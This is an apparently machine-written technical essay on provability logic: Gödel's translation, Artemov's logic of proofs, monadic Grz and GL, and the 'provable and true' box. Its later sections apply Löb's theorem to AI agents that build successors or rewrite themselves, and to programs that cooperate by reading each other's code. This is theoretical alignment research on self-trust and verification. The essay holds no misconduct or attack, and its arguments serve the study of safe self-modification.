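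Gödel's translation does not work if the box means only "provable" instead of "provable and true". *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) describes the translation as an implicit version of the Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov account, and notes that intuitionistic logic has the same difficulty with ordinary provability as S4. Even the law of non-contradiction, ¬(p ∧ ¬p), fails. Its translation is □¬(□p ∧ □¬□p). If the box is Prov and p is a tautology, then PA proves □p, so □¬□p is equivalent to Prov(⊥). The whole formula becomes Prov(¬Prov(⊥)), the false statement that PA proves its own consistency.

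Sergei Artemov's logic of proofs offers a different solution. It replaces the box with terms, writing t:A for "t is a proof of A". If s is a proof of A → B and t is a proof of A, then s·t is a proof of B. If t is a proof of A, then !t is a proof of t:A. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) describes the general idea as lifting a formula of S4 to a logic whose boxes carry terms for actual proofs in arithmetic. For example, □p → □□p becomes x:p → !x:(x:p).

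PA proves reflection for explicit proofs. For each particular number n, it proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A", because either n codes such a proof and PA proves A, or n does not and PA proves that it does not. Löb's theorem prevents PA from combining these infinitely many implications into the single statement "if some number codes a proof of A, then A". The logic of proofs avoids that statement because it never replaces the particular proof with "some proof".

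Artemov showed that S4 proves a modal formula exactly when its boxes can be replaced by proof terms to give a theorem of the logic of proofs. Together with T, this gives a reading of intuitionistic logic with a proof term at every box. This reading is closer to the constructive account than the Grz reading is, because the terms show how one proof is built from others.

Defenders of the Grz reading can reply that intuitionistic logic gives no reason to prefer either reading. S4 does not prove Grzegorczyk's axiom, so no choice of terms turns it into a theorem of the logic of proofs. But S4 and Grz are both companions of intuitionistic logic, so the two readings validate exactly the same intuitionistic formulas. The missing proofs can also be recovered. If a translated disjunction is true, one of its sides is true and therefore provable, and a search through all proofs in PA will eventually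 find a proof of it. This reply does not fully meet the objection, because constructively a proof of the disjunction should already indicate which side holds.

### Quantifiers over one variable

For full predicate logic, the last link of the chain fails because Solovay's theorem does not extend to predicate GL, as Montagna showed. Esakia therefore suggested studying monadic logics, meaning here those whose formulas contain only one variable, x. The quantifiers ∀x and ∃x then behave like additional modal operators. Japaridze proved that Solovay's theorem does extend to monadic GL.

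Bezhanishvili, Brantley and Ilin (2021), in *Monadic Intuitionistic and Modal Logics Admitting Provability Interpretations*, examine the remaining links. The translation extends to quantifiers by T(∀xA) = □∀xT(A) and T(∃xA) = ∃xT(A), and it embeds monadic intuitionistic logic into both monadic S4 and monadic Grz. But the splitting translation does not embed monadic Grz into monadic GL. Esakia had observed this without publishing a proof. The counterexample comes from Casari's formula:

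∀x((P(x) → ∀yP(y)) → ∀yP(y)) → ∀xP(x).

In the one-variable language, ∀yP(y) is ∀xP(x). Monadic Grz does not prove the T-translation of this formula, but monadic GL proves its splitting translation.

The points of a monadic model can be thought of as individuals, grouped into worlds, and the accessibility relation as specifying what each individual can become. If one individual in a world can become something in another world, or in the same one, then every individual in the first world must also be able to become something in the second. Consider a single world with two individuals, a and b, where each can remain as it is, a can also become b, and P is true only of b. In S4, the translated formula simplifies to

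□∀x(□(□P(x) → □∀xP(x)) → □∀xP(x)) → □∀xP(x).

□∀xP(x) is false at both points, because P is false of a. But □P(x) is true at b, so □P(x) → □∀xP(x) is false there. Since b is accessible from both points, □(□P(x) → □∀xP(x)) is false at both. The antecedent of the whole formula is therefore true, but its consequent is false.

For propositional logic, deleting the loops turned such a countermodel into a model of GL, but that is impossible here. Without its loop, b cannot become anything. But b must be able to become something in the world it shares with a, because a can become b. Adding a new individual for b to become creates the same requirement for the new individual, and so on without end, whereas GL excludes endless paths. So in a finite model of monadic GL, no individual can become another individual in the same world.

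Esakia proposed repairing this by adding Casari's formula to monadic intuitionistic logic and its translation to monadic Grz. Bezhanishvili and colleagues proved that this restores both embeddings. In the finite models of the strengthened Grz, no individual can become a different one in the same world, so deleting the loops again produces models of monadic GL. With Japaridze's theorem, the strengthened logics also have a reading in PA.

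With this repair, the provability reading applies to a stronger logic than ordinary intuitionistic logic. The stronger logic proves Kuroda's formula, ∀x¬¬P(x) → ¬¬∀xP(x), which ordinary intuitionistic logic does not prove. Heyting regarded the formula's unprovability as one of the most striking features of intuitionistic logic. Adding Casari's formula yields no new propositional theorems.

The theory of companions also breaks down for monadic logics. *Failure of the Blok-Esakia Theorem in the monadic setting* (Bezhanishvili and Carai, 2024) shows that the correspondence between extensions of intuitionistic logic and extensions of Grz is no longer an isomorphism. *Failure of Esakia's theorem in the monadic setting* (Bezhanishvili and Carai, 2024) proves that monadic intuitionistic logic has no greatest companion. Monadic Grz is one companion, and a logic based on a weakened modal form of Kuroda's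 formula is another. Any logic that contains both proves the translation of Kuroda's formula, but monadic intuitionistic logic does not prove Kuroda's formula, so no such logic is a companion. According to Bezhanishvili and Carai's 2025 paper, adding Casari's formula solves this problem too, because the strengthened monadic Grz is the greatest companion of the strengthened intuitionistic logic.

Bezhanishvili and Khan nevertheless prove in *The Monadic Grzegorczyk Logic* (2024) that monadic Grz is complete for its finite models, and hence decidable, and that it is exactly the one-variable part of predicate Grz. Pankratyev claimed in 1989 that T embeds full intuitionistic predicate logic into predicate Grz, but his proof used another translation, which Inoué showed in 1992 to be unfaithful. Bezhanishvili and Carai list the question as open.

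## Does "provable and true" let a reasoning agent trust its own proofs?

Löb's theorem also limits programs that act on proofs. An agent might take an action only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. Before such an agent builds a successor or rewrites its own program, it should establish that the new version will act well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the resulting difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents. An agent tiles if it approves successors similar to itself, as identical tiles repeat across a plane.

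### The Löbian obstacle

For simplicity, let the agent reason in PA. A real agent would need a theory that also describes its surroundings, but Löb's theorem would apply to that theory too. Let A be the sentence "if the successor takes action b, the goal will be achieved". The successor takes b only if it has found a PA-proof of A. The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. If the successor takes b, then Prov(A). The agent can prove this by examining the successor's program.
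2. If Prov(A), then A.
3. So if the successor takes b, the goal will be achieved.

Step 2 is an instance of reflection. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it only if PA already proves A, so the agent can approve only actions it could have justified without the successor. This defeats the purpose of delegating. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle" that a theory of trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do.

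If the successor has already produced a proof of A, the agent can check the proof and conclude A for itself. But the agent must approve the successor before the proofs exist, which is difficult because it has to reason about "some proof" instead of a particular one.

A stronger theory solves the problem for one generation. Let PA′ be PA plus every instance of Prov(A) → A. These axioms are all true, and an agent that reasons in PA′ can approve a successor that reasons in PA. But Löb's theorem also holds for PA′, so the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons in PA′. With this method, each successor must use a weaker theory than its builder. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes work on the obstacle as aiming to reason about successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism". An agent that adopted reflection for its own theory would be inconsistent, and one that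 approved only what it had already proved would be too conservative to delegate.

### What the strong box changes

The strong box looks like a remedy because ⊡A → A is a tautology. It also seems to give PA a proof of its own consistency, since PA proves ⊡¬⊡⊥. The corresponding formula for the ordinary box, □¬□⊥, is false.

But ¬⊡⊥ means only that ⊥ is not both true and provable. Since ⊥ is false, this holds whether or not PA is consistent. PA proves ¬⊡⊥ as a tautology, so it also proves that ¬⊡⊥ is provable. Even PA plus the false axiom Prov(⊥), which proves its own inconsistency, proves ⊡¬⊡⊥ when ⊡ is read as "true and provable in that theory".

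The strong box does not help the agent approve its successor either. From the successor's program, the agent can infer □A. To use ⊡A → A, it must first derive ⊡A from □A. But □A → ⊡A is short for □A → (A ∧ □A), which is equivalent to □A → A, so the agent still needs reflection.

One might instead program the successor to act only when ⊡A holds. It would then have to test whether A is true as well as search for a proof. If A describes the result of a short computation, the successor can run the computation, and the agent can prove that the successor will act only if A is true. But the computation alone provides this assurance. When A concerns the future effects of an action, the successor has no such test available when it decides.

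### Why Grz can contain reflection

The proof of Löb's theorem does not work for ⊡. If it did, it would produce a contradiction, because Grz includes both reflection and necessitation. The proof begins with a self-referential sentence, which PA constructs using the diagonal lemma, and that lemma applies only to formulas P(x) about the codes of sentences. The sentence ⊡A is A ∧ Prov(A), which contains A itself as well as its code, so logicians call ⊡ an operator on sentences rather than a predicate of their codes.

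By Tarski's theorem, which *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states alongside Löb's, no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. We therefore can't turn ⊡ into an arithmetical predicate in the obvious way, by writing "x is true and x is provable".

Tarski's theorem does not settle the matter alone, because a different formula might do the same work. Prov(x) is in fact true of exactly the right codes. But PA cannot prove that it matches ⊡, and no other predicate does better:

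**Theorem.** If PA is consistent, there is no sentence k for which PA proves k ↔ ¬⊡k.

Suppose PA proves k ↔ ¬(k ∧ Prov(k)) for some sentence k. If k were false, the right-hand side would be true, and so k would be true. Hence PA proves k, and from the equivalence it proves ¬Prov(k). But since PA proves k, it also proves Prov(k), by Löb's first condition, so PA is inconsistent.

If PA proved P(A) ↔ ⊡A for some predicate P and every sentence A, the diagonal lemma would supply a sentence k that PA proves equivalent to ¬P(k), and hence to ¬⊡k. The theorem excludes this, so no such P exists. The equivalence k ↔ ¬⊡k can still be true, although PA cannot prove it. It is true exactly when k is true and unprovable, as Gödel's sentence G is.

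Richard Montague proved a general result of this kind in 1963. A theory is inconsistent if it has enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma and a predicate P such that it proves P(A) → A for every sentence A, and proves P(A) whenever it proves A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence k for which the theory proves k ↔ ¬P(k). Since P(k) implies k, and k implies ¬P(k), the theory proves ¬P(k). It therefore proves k, and hence P(k), which is a contradiction. Prov avoids this contradiction because PA does not prove reflection for it, and ⊡ avoids it because ⊡ is not a predicate.

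When P means "is known", philosophers call the argument the knower paradox. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses it against the claim that Gödel's theorem shows that human minds are not machines. He argues that this claim assumes we can reason coherently about our own mathematical attitudes, and that the paradox gives strong reasons to doubt that assumption.

In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004), Marchal illustrates the difference between the two boxes with a puzzle adapted from Raymond Smullyan. On an island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells a visitor, "You will never know that I am a knight", where knowing means believing correctly. A visitor who reasons well and trusts the rules of the island reaches a contradiction, so no native can say this to such a visitor. If the native says "believe" instead of "know", there need be no contradiction.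 The native may be a knight, but the visitor cannot consistently believe it while also believing that all his own beliefs are true.

Marchal (2005) comes closest to applying Grz to a reasoning agent. In a mailing-list message, Marchal defines a machine's knowledge as formal provability together with truth, and obtains Grz. The message does not discuss successors, and no published work appears to use Grz to justify trusting one.

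### Knowing one's own program

An agent that builds a successor knows the successor's program, which makes it hard to keep knowledge as an operator. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2013) studies a knowledge operator K added to the language of PA. The background theory, epistemic arithmetic, includes the principles of S4 for K, such as Kφ → φ, and the claim that the machine knows these principles. William Reinhardt had shown that such a machine cannot know which program generates its knowledge, but Timothy Carlson proved that it can know that some program does.

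Alexander proves that a machine can know its exact program if it does not have to know that its knowledge is truthful. For each number n, he describes a set of axioms, one of which states that program n lists everything the machine knows. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result on programs that refer to themselves, there is some n for which program n lists the consequences of those axioms. If "known" then means "follows from the axioms", all the axioms are true, and so is everything the machine knows, although the machine does not know this general fact. According to *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011), a truthful machine with basic logic and arithmetic can know that it is truthful or know its own Gödel number, "but not both".

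Montague's argument explains the conflict. Once a machine knows its program, it can replace "I know A" with "my program outputs the code of A", which is a predicate, so the diagonal lemma applies. PA's two boxes illustrate the same choice between a known program and provable reflection. PA can describe the program behind □, a search through all proofs, but cannot prove reflection for □. It can prove reflection for ⊡, but cannot prove that any program's output matches ⊡. To evaluate a successor, the agent needs a notion tied to a known program, and ⊡ is not tied to one.

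A machine can know both the program and the truthfulness of a different machine. Alexander reports that if machines are ranked so that no chain descends forever, each can know the exact programs of all the others and the truthfulness of those ranked below it. If some chain does descend forever, no such machines exist that also know elementary facts about computable ordinals. Alexander does not discuss successors, but his result suggests that the descent from PA′ to PA is not unique to those two theories, and that ordering theories or machines by strength cannot give an endless line of successors this kind of trust.

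### Does S4 fail for reflective agents?

Philosophers have long used S4 as a logic of knowledge, with the box read as "the agent knows that". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that S4 fails for agents who can reason about self-referential sentences. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the K axiom, necessitation, □A → □□A, and a sentence B equivalent to □B → A. If there is such a B for every A, S4 proves the GL schema and becomes inconsistent, because it also has reflection and necessitation. Ahrenbach argues that S5 and KD45, the usual logic of belief, also fail for these agents.

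The derivation is correct, but S4 does not itself provide the sentence B. Ahrenbach replies that people understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", so a logic that excludes them cannot model human-like reasoners. Here Ahrenbach assumes that an agent that can reason about self-reference must have self-referential sentences for its own knowledge operator. The arithmetical reading of Grz is a counterexample. PA has self-referential sentences for every predicate in its language, and ⊡ satisfies all of S4, but if A is ⊥, then B would be the sentence k that the theorem above shows does not exist.

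Ahrenbach also points out that common knowledge has a self-referential definition: A is common knowledge if A is true and everyone knows that A is common knowledge. But unlike the paradoxical sentences, this definition never puts what it defines under a negation or in the antecedent of a conditional. One can therefore accept definitions of this kind without accepting the paradoxical ones.

Ahrenbach's objection does apply to an agent that represents its knowledge as a predicate of sentences, but his repair also fails for such an agent. He proposes two logics that drop □A → □□A for knowledge and belief. Beliefs must be consistent, and an agent may believe A only if it does not believe that it doesn't know A (in the weaker logic, only if it does not know that it doesn't know A). Neither logic proves Löb's theorem, but both keep reflection and necessitation for knowledge, which are all that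 Montague's argument needs. If there is a sentence k equivalent to "the agent does not know k", both logics prove that the agent does not know k, then k, and then that the agent knows k, which is a contradiction. Ahrenbach tests his logics only against Löb's theorem and does not consider this derivation, although he introduces sentences of this form at the start of his paper.

### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

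Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose that the players are programs that can read each other's code, and that each cooperates if and only if PA proves that the other cooperates. If they are copies of the same program, one sentence p, "this program cooperates with its copy", describes both. Then PA proves p ↔ □p, the equivalence that Henkin asked about, and by Löb's theorem it proves p, so both programs cooperate.

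The strong box would not guarantee this. Reflection, ⊡p → p, which made the strong box attractive as a basis for trust, is a tautology, so the equivalence p ↔ ⊡p reduces to p → □p. PA proves p → □p for the true sentence 0 = 0, the false sentence 0 = 1, and Prov(⊥), which it cannot decide. The equivalence is therefore compatible with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with his logics would cooperate. If each of two copies of an agent cooperates exactly when it knows that the other does, his axioms do not determine whether they cooperate. In a model with a single point that is accessible from itself, "p if and only if the agent knows p" holds whether p is true or false.

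Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so a practical version needs a limit k on proof length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded form of Löb's theorem due to Andrew Critch. Let φ(k) say that two copies of the program with limit k cooperate. If φ(k) has a proof of length at most k, the program finds it and cooperates. The formal system can verify this implication for all large k, so by the bounded theorem, φ(k) does have such a proof for every k above some threshold. Critch had assumed that the work of checking a proof inside the system grows linearly with the proof's length. The 2026 paper needs only a polynomial bound, which it proves.

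*Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the size of the threshold as an open problem, asking how much longer the shortest proof of A can be than a given proof of Prov(A) → A. It says an explicit polynomial bound for a standard system would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first step, it suggests running a bounded proof search for two specific programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

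### Using a logic without proving it sound

Another response to the obstacle, raised in online discussion, separates using a logic from proving it sound. Any agent that acts on proofs in a logic L already relies on L. On this proposal, its confidence in L is a belief about how the formulas of L relate to the world, not a theorem of L. The same confidence should extend to a proof in L from any source, including a successor, so the agent doesn't need to prove reflection.

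Critics reply that the proposal does not specify how the agent would reason differently. If the belief becomes an axiom, the result is a stronger logic L′, as PA′ was stronger than PA. An agent using L′ can trust agents that use L, but not agents that use L′, including itself. If the belief does not become an axiom and the agent reasons as before, the original argument still applies. The proposal's defender answers that a successor assigned to produce proofs in L needs no beliefs about L, so it does not matter whether the successor uses L′.

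This answer works for a subordinate that only proves theorems. An agent using PA′ can prove □A → A for provability in PA, and therefore □A → ⊡A, so it can move from "provable" to "provable and true". But a successor that takes over the agent's whole role must also decide whether to trust its own successors, and it needs PA′ to do that, so the same obstacle returns.

### Trust without full reflection

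Proof-based agents can still approve similar successors in some settings. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reports that Fallenstein and Soares had constructed such agents for environments about which the agent can prove certain basic properties, and shows that these environments include causal graphs with a specific structure.

Recent work mostly drops the requirement of proof. Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues sketch results for agents that maximize expected utility. In their simplest result, an agent chooses a policy for every situation in advance. If utility depends only on how the agent behaves, a policy that includes self-modification has the same expected utility as one that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find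 this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, and no version of it has to trust another. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, their first theorem must also assume that its separate choices are well coordinated. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good, and they look for weaker assumptions.

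*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise avoids exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to derive a different limit. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of what programs compute, so no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. An agent may still be able to prove that a particular modification is safe, and it can reject any modification for which it finds no proof. The Löbian obstacle affects even this agent if its modified version will itself act on proofs in the same theory.
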